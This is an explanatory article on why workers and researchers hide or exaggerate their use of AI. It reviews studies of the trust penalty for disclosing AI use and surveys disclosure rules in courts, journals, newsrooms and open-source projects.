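People who take part in online research for money have even less reason to disclose their AI use. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly to their records on the research platform Prolific, so it did not have to rely on self-reports. Between December 2022 and February 2026, ChatGPT supplied or materially contributed to answers in 1% of 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the participants accounted for 64% of the affected submissions.

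Researchers approved and paid for 99.6% of the submissions made with AI and 99.7% of the others. For 60 of the submissions made with AI, the ChatGPT conversation showed that the study's instructions banned AI, and researchers approved and paid for all 60. With so few cases, the true rejection rate for such submissions could still be as high as about 5%. Researchers probably did not notice the AI use, so the payments don't show that they tolerated it. Prolific's optional AI detector checks only open-ended answers, and about half of the assisted submissions involved multiple-choice questions, ratings or other fixed formats.

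Sehgal and colleagues also asked a separate group of 2,500 Prolific participants whether they had used AI to help with a study. Of those asked directly, 11% said they had. The others saw a list of statements and reported only how many were true, so nobody could tell which ones applied to them. By comparing responses to lists with and without the statement about AI, the researchers estimated that 14% had used it, which is not significantly higher than 11%. Among the 408 people with ChatGPT histories, the figure was 68%.

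Part of that gap arises because all 408 participants used ChatGPT every week, compared with 63% of the people surveyed. But if weekly users in the survey were like the 408, at least 43% of those surveyed would have used AI on a study, three times the share the survey found. People may have forgotten a single use or been unwilling to report it, even anonymously. The 68% may also be too high, because the 408 averaged over 1,700 submissions each, and even an accurate classifier could wrongly flag many participants once.

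### Claiming more than is true

The opposite pressure leads people to exaggerate. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that employees do this even when AI slows them down, and that they lie about how much it has helped them. The best-documented figure comes from a survey of 1,000 US workers by Visier, a workforce analytics firm, published at the end of September 2026. *Faking it* (McEachran, 2026) reports that 48% of them admitted exaggerating their AI use or expertise to colleagues or leaders.

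Workers can exaggerate how often they use AI or how well they understand it. If an employee says she uses AI every day but uses it once a week, her employer could find out from a dashboard. A false claim to understand AI agents is much harder to catch. Andrea Derler, who leads research at Visier, said that employees are more likely to exaggerate if their employer requires AI use or if they feel that their performance rating depends on it. Workers in both situations have a reason to exaggerate, but people in jobs where AI matters a great deal may be more likely both to face a requirement and to exaggerate. Visier also sells workforce data to employers, who need it more if they can't believe what staff tell them.

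Job losses were among the top concerns in the survey, at 24%, and fear of losing a job was also one of the main reasons workers in Ivanti's survey hid their AI use. This fear can evidently lead workers to hide or exaggerate their use, depending on whether they think their employer will replace the workers who use AI or the ones who don't.

Exaggeration may be declining. *Workers are lying less about AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a survey of 2,037 US workers by the software company WalkMe. The share who had pretended to know about AI in a meeting fell from 45.2% in 2025 to 28.3% in 2026, and the share who had passed off AI's work as their own fell from 48.7% to 32.5%. But Dan Adika, WalkMe's chief executive, suspects that workers have become overconfident. If he is right, some have stopped pretending only because they now believe what they say.

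*Millions of employees are 'faking it' at work under AI pressure* (Tilo, 2026) reports a finding by the staffing company Addison Group that 36% of the US workforce had exaggerated their knowledge, skills or experience. That figure covers skills of any kind, not just AI skills, and includes claims on résumés. Hiding AI use can also make a person seem more skilled than they are. In the survey that Euronews reports, 64% had used AI for work they could not have done alone, and a quarter worried that their employer overestimated their ability.

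### When hiding pays

A simple model shows when a worker who has used AI is better off hiding it. Let *d* be what she loses by disclosing her AI use and *c* what she loses if she hides it and someone exposes her. If the chance of exposure is *p*, hiding costs her *p* · *c* on average. Hiding is the cheaper choice when

*p* · *c* < *d*, or *p* < *d*/*c*.

*The transparency dilemma* reports that workers lose more trust when someone else exposes their AI use than when they disclose it themselves, so the loss from exposure (*c*) is normally larger than the loss from disclosure (*d*). Suppose, purely for illustration, that a worker would lose 10 points of reputation by disclosing and 25 by being exposed. Her expected loss is then smaller if she hides her AI use, as long as the chance of exposure is below 40%. If that chance is 5%, she loses only 1.25 points on average by hiding.

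Her employer could respond with a rule that adds a 25-point punishment for hidden use. It could also declare an amnesty, promising that managers will not hold disclosed use against anyone. Colleagues and clients might still judge her for it, so suppose the amnesty reduces her loss from disclosure from 10 points to 4. Better detection might raise the chance of exposure from 5% to 30%. All the numbers in the table are illustrative.

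| Measure | Cost of disclosure (*d*) | Cost of exposure (*c*) | Hiding pays below | Chance of exposure (*p*) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 25 | 40% | 5% | Hide |
| Rule with punishment | 10 | 50 | 20% | 5% | Hide |
| Amnesty | 4 | 25 | 16% | 5% | Hide |
| Better detection | 10 | 25 | 40% | 30% | Hide |
| Rule and better detection | 10 | 50 | 20% | 30% | Disclose |
| Amnesty and better detection | 4 | 25 | 16% | 30% | Disclose |

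Given these numbers, no single measure is enough, except possibly harsher punishment or a complete amnesty. A formal disclosure rule does little if nobody can tell who is breaking it, as when 60 research submissions earned payment despite a ban.

The worker can also stop using AI. Suppose that AI is worth 8 points to her in better or faster work. Under the rule with better detection, she loses 10 points by disclosing her AI use and an average of 15 by hiding it, so her best choice is to stop using AI and lose 8. Under the amnesty with better detection, she loses only 4 by disclosing, so she keeps using AI and says so. Almog's freelancers, who could not hide their AI use, cut back on it and made more mistakes. An employer that wants its staff to use AI openly therefore has to reduce the penalty for disclosure, because detection and punishment may drive them away from useful tools.

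The chance of exposure also grows with each piece of work. If the risks are independent, a 5% risk on each piece becomes a 64% risk of being exposed at least once over 20 pieces. If the worker loses her 10 points only the first time she discloses, because colleagues lower their opinion of her once and no further, she would do better to disclose at the start than to risk losing 25. Workers who consider each report separately will tend to miss this.

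The model can explain why most of the freelancers said nothing even though they thought exposure was likely. They expected a client who recognised AI to accept it, so they saw *c* as close to zero. The clients who wanted to know beforehand may have disagreed.

Where an employer rewards AI use, *d* becomes negative and a worker gains by disclosing that she used AI. She may then also gain by claiming to have used AI when she didn't, and AI-detection software will not deter her from doing so.

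## Does the penalty fade as AI use becomes normal?

Workers would have much less reason to hide their AI use if colleagues stopped judging them negatively for it. In one experiment at Microsoft, nearly all the engineers used AI themselves, and researchers detected no penalty. But in another set of experiments, managers distrusted AI users even when the managers used AI too. The penalty became too small to detect only where the organisation encouraged AI use.

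The penalty could shrink if AI use became common enough that it no longer seemed odd, if an authority such as an employer or a professional body approved of it, or if the tools improved enough that people worried less about mistakes. These changes often happen together, but not always. In a law firm where every associate secretly uses a chatbot, AI use is common but nobody has approved it. If the partners then say they want everyone to use one, they approve the practice without making it more common. An employer that wants its staff to be open about using AI needs to know which change matters most, because it can approve AI use quickly but can't make a chatbot more accurate.

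### Engineers who nearly all use AI

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, by Jenna Butler of Microsoft and her colleagues, reports an experiment with 447 of the company's software engineers in October and November 2025. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code. A short message with each piece disclosed whether the author had used AI to help generate it. The supposed author was either a Level 1 engineer, the most junior grade, or a Principal engineer, several grades higher. Every reviewer saw all four combinations of rank and AI use, and the researchers randomly matched the combinations to the code.

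The engineers rated the code and its author, and said how likely they would be to recommend the author for a job. AI use made no detectable difference to any of these answers. The effect on the author's rated competence was *d* = −0.07 (negative values mean lower ratings for AI users), compared with −0.31 in Gai's code-review experiment at a large Chinese technology company.

A small penalty could still exist at Microsoft. AI use lowered the average on the combined competence scale by 0.03, and the data are compatible with anything from a drop of 0.13 to a rise of 0.06. The penalty Gai found would be about 0.28 on that scale, so the Microsoft penalty is probably less than half as large and may be zero.

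This conclusion depends on the engineers having noticed that the author used AI, which the researchers did not check for each participant. Some clearly did notice, because in their optional written feedback, engineers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 comments on code labelled as AI-assisted and in 7 of 236 comments on the rest. But if only half of the engineers noticed the sentence about AI, the average effect would be half of the effect on those who did. The data would then be compatible with a drop of up to 0.26 among those who noticed, nearly as large as Gai's.

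The author's rank did affect the ratings. Reviewers rated junior authors 0.18 lower than senior ones on the competence scale. They also judged the same code to be lower in quality, less readable and less secure when its author was junior. The comparison with AI use is uneven, though, because the author's rank appeared with a name and picture in a header that stayed on the screen, while AI use appeared only in one sentence of the message.

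Junior engineers are common at software companies, yet reviewers still marked them down. Evidently, a common trait can still lower a person's rating if others take it as a sign of how skilled that person is. If reviewers object to AI use mainly because it is unusual, the penalty should fade as more people use it, but it could last even then if they think using AI reveals a lack of skill.

There are other reasons to be careful with the Microsoft result. The company sells AI coding tools, and the participants were all employees who emailed their results to the study's coordinator, so some may have been reluctant to mark a colleague down for using such a tool. The researchers also did not preregister the study by publicly committing to an analysis plan before they collected the data. This left them freer to choose a convenient analysis, although all the ratings led to the same conclusion.

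The experiment also can't separate the effects of common use, approval and better tools, any or all of which could have removed the penalty. Nearly all the engineers (97.8%) used AI to generate code, and 55% did so often or always. They were very comfortable with managers and colleagues knowing about it, averaging 6.17 out of 7. Their employer was promoting AI at the time, and coding tools had been improving quickly.

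### What adoption alone would predict

Butler and colleagues think the penalty was absent because their reviewers were so used to AI. They point out that in Gai's experiment *d* was −0.46 among reviewers who had not adopted the company's AI tool, but only −0.02 among those who had. These two figures can be used to predict the penalty in a company with more adopters. If *a* is the share of reviewers who have adopted AI, the average is

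*d* = −0.46 × (1 − *a*) − 0.02 × *a*.

With 41% adoption, the rate at Gai's company, this gives −0.28, close to the −0.31 that her team measured. With 97.8% adoption, as at Microsoft, it gives

−0.46 × 0.022 − 0.02 × 0.978 ≈ −0.03.

The measured effect of −0.07 is so close to this prediction that the difference could easily be chance.

The prediction assumes that adopting AI makes people more tolerant of others using it. But people who never minded AI could simply have adopted it first. If their more disapproving colleagues later start using it without changing their minds, the average penalty would stay at −0.28 however many people adopted AI. Both explanations could also be partly true. The table shows what each assumption predicts for a company that goes from 41% to 97.8% adoption.

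| Effect of adopting AI on a disapproving reviewer | Predicted *d* at 97.8% adoption |
|---|---|
| Becomes as tolerant as the early adopters | −0.03 |
| Moves halfway towards them | −0.15 |
| Does not change | −0.28 |

The largest penalty compatible with the Microsoft data is about −0.14 on Gai's scale. If the reviewers noticed the label, this is hard to reconcile with the assumption that adoption changes nobody, and the halfway case also falls just outside the range. The result is therefore some evidence that using AI makes people more tolerant. But it comes from comparing two companies in different countries, and people who choose to work for a company that sells AI may have been more tolerant from the start.

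The assumption is least likely to hold for people who adopt AI because they have to. At the Chinese medical-device company with a monthly quota, employees sent many repeated or off-task queries to meet it. An engineer who does this is counted as an adopter, but she has learned little that would make her think better of a colleague who uses AI. Mandates may therefore increase adoption faster than tolerance of people who use AI.

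### Managers who use AI but distrust others who do

Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and his colleagues found a large penalty that persisted even among managers who used AI themselves. Most of their six studies, published in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026, involved a game with real money. Dolan (2026) describes the game in *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job*. Workers first wrote a social media post to promote a university research platform and reported how many minutes they had spent on it. The researchers ran the posts through detection software, which classified each as the worker's own writing, AI-generated or plagiarised.

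People from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada then acted as the workers' supervisors. They saw only the software's verdict, not the posts, and decided whether to rely on a worker's time report or pay to verify it. A supervisor earned $1.50 for relying on an honest report, nothing for relying on an exaggerated one, and $1.00 after paying to verify a report.

In the first study, 392 full-time managers with an average of 10.5 years of supervisory experience played this game. The probability that they would rely on the report was 68% when the worker had written the post unaided, 24% when AI had generated it, and 11% when the worker had plagiarised it. The managers therefore treated AI users more like plagiarists than like people who wrote their own posts.

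Because of how the payments work, the gap may overstate the difference in trust. If *p* is the chance that a worker is honest, relying on the report earns an average of 1.50 × *p* dollars, which is more than $1.00 only if *p* is above two-thirds. A manager who thinks that 70% of unaided writers and 60% of AI users are honest should therefore rely on every unaided writer and check every AI user. The drop from 68% to 24% shows that managers acted differently towards AI users, but not that they thought AI users were only about a third as honest.

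The game also measures trust in a worker's honesty much more directly than trust in their ability. The quality of the post did not affect the manager's earnings, so even a manager who thought the AI user was brilliant could have good reason to check the report. AI can write a short post in seconds, which leaves more room to exaggerate the time spent on it. Trust was also lower on standard survey questions, so the distrust was not confined to the game. It remained after the researchers accounted for how competent and professional the managers thought the worker was, which suggests that doubts about ability were not the main cause.

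This could explain why using AI did not make the managers more trusting, even though the adopters in Gai's experiment imposed almost no penalty. Gai's reviewers were judging competence, and reviewers who use AI may have learned that skilled people use it too. Managers who use AI have also learned how quickly it writes, but that gives them no reason to believe someone who claims to have spent half an hour on an AI-generated post. Familiarity may therefore remove doubts about skill but not about effort or honesty.

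Workers who disclose their own AI use might do better than those in the game, whose managers learned of it from detection software. Schilke and Reimann found that people lose the most trust when someone else exposes their AI use. The 24% may therefore be too pessimistic for an employee who mentions AI before anyone asks.

Schilke and Reimann expect the penalty to last even as AI spreads. In their article for the University of Arizona, they write that a positive view of technology reduced the penalty only slightly. But someone can like technology without using AI for the work in question, and may still think that a professor should grade essays herself.

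### Permission and encouragement

Meyers and colleagues also found that managers distrusted AI users regardless of how important the task was, but that the organisation's policy made a difference. בליזובסקי (2026), in *שימוש בבינה מלאכותית בעבודה פוגע באמון המנהלים*, a Hebrew-language report on the research, writes that trust still fell when the organisation merely permitted AI. When the organisation explicitly encouraged it, the penalty weakened and was no longer statistically significant.

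A penalty that isn't statistically significant may still exist. Suppose managers in a study relied on AI users 12 percentage points less often than on other workers, with a margin of error of 15 points. The result would not be significant because the true difference could be zero, but it could also be as large as 27 points, which would matter a great deal to the workers. The penalty could also be significant under one policy and not under another by chance, so researchers have to test directly whether the penalty differs between the two policies before they can credit a policy with reducing it.

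Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, writes that AI users were trusted less even at workplaces that encouraged them to use it. But Dolan and בליזובסקי, who describe the same studies in more detail, both report that encouragement made the penalty insignificant. Their account is more reliable, but it doesn't mean that encouragement restored trust completely.

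Encouraging AI use may reduce the penalty more than permitting it does, because encouragement changes how the employee's choice looks. A manager can still think an employee took the easy way out by using AI that the organisation only permits, but if the organisation asked staff to use it, she did what it wanted. This fits Schilke and Reimann's argument that disclosing AI use lowers trust by making people doubt whether the use was legitimate, since an employer has the authority to settle part of that question.

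A policy can't change how long AI takes to write a post. If encouragement really made managers more willing to believe a time report, their distrust can't have come only from their estimate of how fast AI works. Some of it was probably a reaction to the AI use itself. Or the managers may have expected workers to be more honest when AI was welcome, because workers would have less need to pretend the job had taken a long time.

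About one in five workers in the Danish survey had an employer that allowed chatbots but did not encourage their use. If the findings of Meyers and colleagues hold outside the game, these workers may still lose their managers' trust for using chatbots.

An employer's approval also has limited reach. A consulting firm can ask its managers for reports written with AI, but it can't decide what a client thinks of those reports. Similarly, a university may encourage a tool that individual supervisors dislike. Meyers and colleagues included such supervisors in their sixth study, in which academics assessed real work by their graduate students. בליזובסקי describes the loss of trust as consistent across the research.

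### When AI is the custom

Kornowicz and colleagues tested the effect of common use by varying only what people at an imaginary consulting firm usually did. Their 245 participants imagined that a client had disliked their market analysis and rated their regret on a five-point scale. Where the custom was to ask a senior analyst, participants who had used AI reported 1.14 points more regret than those who had asked the analyst. Where the custom was to use AI, the difference was 0.62 points, a reduction of a little under half.

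Participants who followed the custom of using AI even reported more regret (about 3.9) than those who ignored it and asked the analyst (about 3.3). Overall, using AI raised regret more than three times as much as going against the custom did. The experiment was modelled on earlier work by Bogard and Shu, who found a stronger effect of custom. In their experiments on medical decisions and sports bets, people came to prefer the algorithm when using it was normal. Kornowicz and colleagues suggest that the higher stakes in those settings may explain part of the difference.

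Some of the remaining regret may have little to do with norms. Many participants thought an expert would have produced a better report, and this belief should weaken if AI tools improve. Participants also tended to place less blame on technology than on people. A new employee whose senior analyst gives bad advice can share the blame with the analyst, but if she relies on a chatbot, she has to answer for the report alone, even if everyone else at the firm uses chatbots too.

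The experiment measured how people expected to feel about their own choice after it had gone wrong, not how colleagues would judge them. The findings therefore support the idea that using AI is easier to justify to oneself when it is common, but they don't show whether managers become more forgiving.

### Change over time

Research that follows people over several years could show whether attitudes are changing, but most of it measures how much they use AI. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use*, followed 71,133 scientists who had published at least one paper as first author every year from 2023 to 2026. They scored each paper's abstract by how closely it resembled AI-written text, and classified those above a certain score as AI-assisted. They then predicted how many AI-assisted abstracts each scientist would have,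 given factors such as field, country and career stage.

The researchers say that a scientist shows "resistance" if fewer of their abstracts appear to be AI-assisted than predicted. In 2023 and 2024 combined, 52.9% of the scientists showed resistance. The share fell to 44.1% in 2025 and to 37.2% in 2026, based on papers up to 23 September that year.

This is good evidence that AI-like writing is spreading, but weaker evidence about attitudes than the word "resistance" suggests. For a scientist with one paper in a year, the prediction is a probability between 0 and 1, so the scientist counts as resistant whenever that abstract isn't classified as AI-assisted. As AI-assisted abstracts become more common, the share of these scientists who count as resistant has to fall, even if nobody's opinion of AI has changed. The researchers also could not observe who had used AI. A scientist might avoid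 it for lack of access, or use it and then rewrite the text.

AI-like writing has spread much faster in some fields than in others. More than half of the initially resistant scientists in mathematics, and in physics and astronomy, still counted as resistant in both 2025 and 2026, compared with about a quarter or less in computer science, engineering and business. Scientists who had worked with a less resistant co-author tended to show less resistance later. They may have picked up the habit from their co-authors, or the co-authors may have edited the abstracts themselves.

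The study gives another reason to doubt that adopting AI makes people tolerant. Scientists who counted as resistant in both 2023–2024 and 2025–2026 already differed from the others before 2023, when generative AI had hardly reached scientific writing. They cited older work, drew on fewer subfields and reused sources more often. Adopters and non-adopters may also have already differed in how they judged other people. If so, the gap between them in Gai's experiment could partly reflect who adopts AI rather than the effect of adopting it.

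Approval can also lag behind use. In a survey cited by Chen and colleagues, about a third of journal editors and editorial board members in history, political science and economics considered it unacceptable for authors to have AI turn their notes into paragraphs. Researchers in another survey generally viewed AI more favourably for editing language than for some other tasks. Scientists could therefore still be penalised for using AI to write a paper after using it to polish one has become ordinary.

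A much smaller study shows how quickly AI use can become almost universal. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% (11 of 21 people) in the first survey to 96% (22 of 23) in the third. The second survey had 36 respondents. Some participants dropped out and others joined, so part of the rise could come from changes in who answered. The researchers treated it as a pilot study and ran no tests of statistical significance.

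People did not judge AI's answers well, even though nearly all of them used it. The participants also tackled four mathematical problems of increasing complexity. On the hardest, only 47.8% of the answers were correct, and confidence in the solutions exceeded accuracy by about 35 percentage points. If heavy users tend to trust AI too much, people in a workplace where the penalty has disappeared may also no longer check each other's work carefully enough. Reviewers who have stopped marking people down for using AI still have good reason to look for its mistakes.

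### Better tools

Better AI tools make mistakes less likely, which weakens one reason for marking AI users down. But they could strengthen another, because evaluators would learn even less from the finished work about the person who submitted it. In the emoji-counting experiment, people punished AI users even when their work was perfectly accurate, although the task's only purpose was to reward effort.

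The experiments at Microsoft and by Meyers and colleagues can't show how better tools affect the penalty. In the Microsoft experiment, Butler's reviewers judged identical code with and without the AI label, and in the game run by Meyers and colleagues, the managers never saw the posts. In a real workplace, colleagues see the results, so if AI helps an engineer deliver code that rarely fails, her reputation may improve regardless of what they think of her using AI.

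The same exposure can also turn people against AI. Tangermann describes the chief executive of a tech recruiting company who received so many AI-generated messages from her employees that she banned AI from internal communication. Another chief executive threatened to fire the next person who sent unedited ChatGPT text. Approval can therefore fall as AI use becomes more common, and leaders who have approved of AI can change their minds.

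People now use pocket calculators at work without comment, and few clients would think less of an accountant for using one. But *What's It Like to Trust an LLM* notes that pupils generally receive a calculator only after they have learned the basic principles of arithmetic, so they can understand and check its answers. By contrast, anyone with an internet connection can use a chatbot built on a large language model, including people who know too little about a subject to notice its mistakes.

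Using a calculator raises no doubts about an accountant's arithmetic because clients can take that skill for granted. By the same reasoning, AI use should become unremarkable sooner for an experienced lawyer than for a trainee, who still has to show that she could do the work herself. Butler and colleagues found no such difference in how AI use affected the ratings of junior and senior authors. But AI use did not detectably lower either group's ratings, so the experiment can't show whose penalty would fade first in a workplace where one still exists.

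## What do professions require people to disclose?

Workers can't always decide whether to mention AI, because courts, journals, newsrooms and open-source software projects have their own rules about AI-assisted work. These rules apply whatever an employer or colleague thinks of the tools. A lawyer in Colorado may have to sign a statement about AI even if she never used it, while many software projects have AI policies that don't cover disclosure. Under most of the rules, a person is responsible for mistakes, not the tool.

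### Law

Chatbots sometimes hallucinate, producing false statements that look genuine, such as a citation to a court case that never took place. Judges have responded with standing orders, instructions that apply to every case before them. The National Law Review's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) dates the first such order on AI to 2023 and reports that hundreds of state and federal judges have since issued orders, local rules or other guidance.

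Some judges require a statement about generative AI with every filing. Nina Wang, a federal judge in Colorado, requires one saying whether it was used, signed by the people who contributed to the filing. In April 2026 she rejected a plaintiff's argument that this violated his right to free speech (The Volokh Conspiracy, *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings*, 2026). A standing order from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, has filers certify either that they used no generative AI or that a human checked any language it drafted. The second option covers such language "even if later edited by a human", so a lawyer who rewrites a chatbot's sentences must still certify that they were checked.

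A lawyer who used AI can also mislead a court by saying nothing about it. Davis (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Texas, assumes that any filing without an AI certification was prepared without AI. In the *Court's Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio bans AI from filings but exempts search engines such as Google and the legal database Westlaw. That exemption has become hard to apply because Google and the legal databases now provide AI summaries. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) notes that many orders also fail to distinguish generative AI from AI in general.

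Other courts emphasize checking over disclosure. The New York courts' October 2026 guide doesn't require lawyers to disclose AI use, but they must verify every citation and document that they did, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026). In November, the Denver-based federal appeals court for the 10th Circuit made human review mandatory for all filings that use AI. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, calls this requirement unprecedented.

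Whoever signs a filing, whether a lawyer or a person without one, is generally responsible for its contents. Under Davis's order, a judge can strike the filing, impose a fine or dismiss the case. Connecticut's judges also threaten sanctions that would end a case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Georgia's Supreme Court banned an assistant district attorney after AI-drafted motions in a murder case. The Superior Court of Cherokee County then began requiring a disclaimer on motions written with AI, WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers* (2026) reports.

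Bar associations advise lawyers on what to tell their own clients about AI, which court orders don't settle. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, has separate guidelines on verification, on disclosure and consent, and on fees. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, advises lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from what people type. Under the opinion, lawyers needn't report every use of AI, but they should tell a client about it if the client asks or if its output will influence a significant decision in the case.

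### Scholarly publishing

Most medical journals require authors to disclose AI use. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* examined 32 orthopaedic and general medical journals, of which 29 had an AI policy and 28 required disclosure. The policies differed on where the disclosure should appear. Eleven journals recommended the methods section and four a separate section, while others asked for it in the cover letter, which normally only the editor sees.

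The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal now require an AI statement in every paper they publish. The statement must name the tools used and the tasks they were used for, and authors remain responsible for checking the output. *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) says there should be no penalty for using AI. The medical journal *JAMA* sets more limits, according to an editor quoted in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026). It permits AI for research and for preparing manuscripts if authors fully disclose it, but not for drafting opinion articles, letters or responses to peer reviewers.

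Many journals exempt AI that only checks grammar and spelling but require disclosure when AI helps to "create, review, revise, or edit" a text. In *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, Matsubara (2026) considers these criteria unclear. An author who asks a chatbot to correct her grammar may get back a paragraph with half its sentences rewritten. Matsubara also points out that journals rarely explain how they evaluate a disclosure, so authors fear that it will count against them.

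Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found that 35 of 65 leading conferences had a disclosure policy. The four societies behind many of these conferences also have rules, but none specifies what details a disclosure should contain.

One conference has enforced its rule on a large scale. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, has a track for papers that argue for a position, and this year it allowed authors to use AI only for copy-editing and similarly minor changes. Authors also had to state how they had used it. The organisers ran the 969 submissions through Pangram, a program that divides a text into passages and estimates whether AI wrote each one. They then rejected 178 papers (18.4%) without review or a normal right of appeal:

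- In 77 papers, Pangram flagged at least 90% of the text.
- In 79, it flagged at least 80%, and the organisers had another reason for suspicion, such as a second rejected paper by the same author.
- In 22, it flagged at least half, and the authors had denied using AI or declared nothing.

For another 123 papers, the organisers required authors to prove that they had followed the rule by supplying a version history. It had to show that the substance of the paper existed before AI edited it and that humans had checked the result. Authors who truthfully declared that they had used AI could have half of a paper flagged without facing rejection.

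### Journalism

Newsroom rules usually come from the publisher. In its August 2023 standards, the Associated Press told staff to treat anything from a generative AI tool as unvetted source material and not to use ChatGPT to write publishable content. It allowed an AI-generated image only if the image was the subject of a story, and it required a label in the caption.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires publishers to disclose when AI generated a text meant to inform people about matters of public interest. It exempts text that a human has reviewed and for which a person or company holds editorial responsibility. The exemption covers a newspaper whose editors check its AI-drafted articles, but a website that publishes such articles unread must label them or risk a fine.

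In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer supplement with a reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist. A freelancer had used AI to produce the list for King Features, a company that supplies articles to newspapers. King Features prohibited the use of AI to create content and said he had not disclosed using it. The company stopped working with him after the list was published.

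### Open-source software

Anyone can propose changes to an open-source program, and the volunteers or employees who maintain it accept or reject them. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024 because of concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. NetBSD, another operating system, accepts AI-generated code only with written approval from its core developers, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*.

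Most popular projects with an AI policy are less strict. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found that 48.8% of 281 such policies required disclosure, 4.6% said it was unnecessary, and 46.6% gave no guidance on it. The FreeCAD design software project asks contributors to disclose AI use in both the description of a proposed change and the permanent record of the code.

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has a more precise rule. Under its *AI Coding Assistants* document, contributors should add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI tool and model version. Each change also carries a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit it. AI agents must not add this line, and the person who adds it must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

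The usual penalty is that maintainers reject the code. In May 2025, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, went further and began asking people who reported security flaws whether they had used AI, and banning anyone whose report they considered AI slop. The bans punish bad reports, not failure to disclose AI use.

The table shows the most common arrangements in each field.

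| Field | What to disclose | To whom | Typical exemptions | Who answers for errors | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI use, human checking or both | The court, and sometimes the client | Search engines under some orders | Whoever signs the filing | Struck filings, fines, dismissal of the case |
| Publishing | The tool and the task | Editors and usually readers | Grammar and spelling checks | The authors | Rejection |
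| Journalism | AI-generated text or images | Editors, and sometimes readers | Text reviewed by an editor, under EU law | The journalist and the publisher | Loss of work, or fines under EU law |
| Software | The tool, and sometimes the model | Maintainers and anyone who reads the code | Varies, and many policies give no guidance | The human who submits the code | Rejected code, bans |

### What disclosure is for

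Disclosure can help hold someone accountable, let others check the work, get a client's consent, or record where the work came from. A rule that does one of these well may be useless for the others.

Accountability depends more on having a named person responsible for the work than on disclosure. A programmer who signs off her code is responsible for it whether or not she adds an "Assisted-by" tag, and a lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it whether or not he discloses using AI. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) argues that disclosure alone does not ensure that authors exercise judgement and take responsibility. For example, someone can truthfully declare that AI wrote half of a paper without having thought about that half.

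Disclosures are more useful for checking work when they specify how AI was used. Glickman, one of the editors in *Generative AI in Publishing*, noted that a bare statement that authors used AI gives an editor little useful information. If authors disclose that AI cleaned the data, a reviewer would know to look for errors there. New York's courts instead make lawyers responsible for checking. This works better than a disclaimer for catching errors, since a judge who reads a disclaimer still has to look up the cases.

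Professionals have to get a client's consent before they do the work. Suppose a judge orders lawyers to check their citations and disclose any use of AI. A lawyer pastes a client's medical records into a public chatbot, checks every citation in the resulting brief, and certifies to the court that she used AI. She has complied with the order, but her client may never learn of it or may learn too late to refuse.

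A record of which AI model was used remains useful long after the work is finished. If developers find that a model tends to introduce a certain security flaw, they can search the Linux kernel's history for changes tagged with that model. However, the tag doesn't show that anyone understood the code. A court certification can confirm that a human checked the text without recording which parts came from AI. *Disclosure is not documentation* makes a similar distinction for research, and the version histories that NeurIPS demanded are closer to documentation than a sentence in the acknowledgements is.

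The EU's exemption for edited articles makes sense if the aim is to make someone responsible for errors, but it doesn't help readers who want to know where a text came from.

### How many people comply?

Far more researchers write with AI than disclose it. In *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025), He and Bu of Peking University found that about 70% of journals had an AI policy, but only 76 of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 (0.1%) disclosed the use of an AI writing tool. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reports that those 76 papers were about one in 40 of the papers in which He and Bu suspected AI use. AI-assisted writing rose about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without.

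The 0.1% is probably too low, because He and Bu's copies came mostly from open-access sources. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) covers a random sample of 12,866 engineering articles, including some from subscription journals. It found that 1.1% of articles from 2024 and 3.7% of those from 2025 stated that AI had helped with the writing. Most of these statements were in Elsevier's articles. In 2025, 7.0% of Elsevier's articles had one, compared with 1.3% of all other articles. Elsevier asks authors for a separate AI declaration, which probably explains more of the difference than authors' honesty does.

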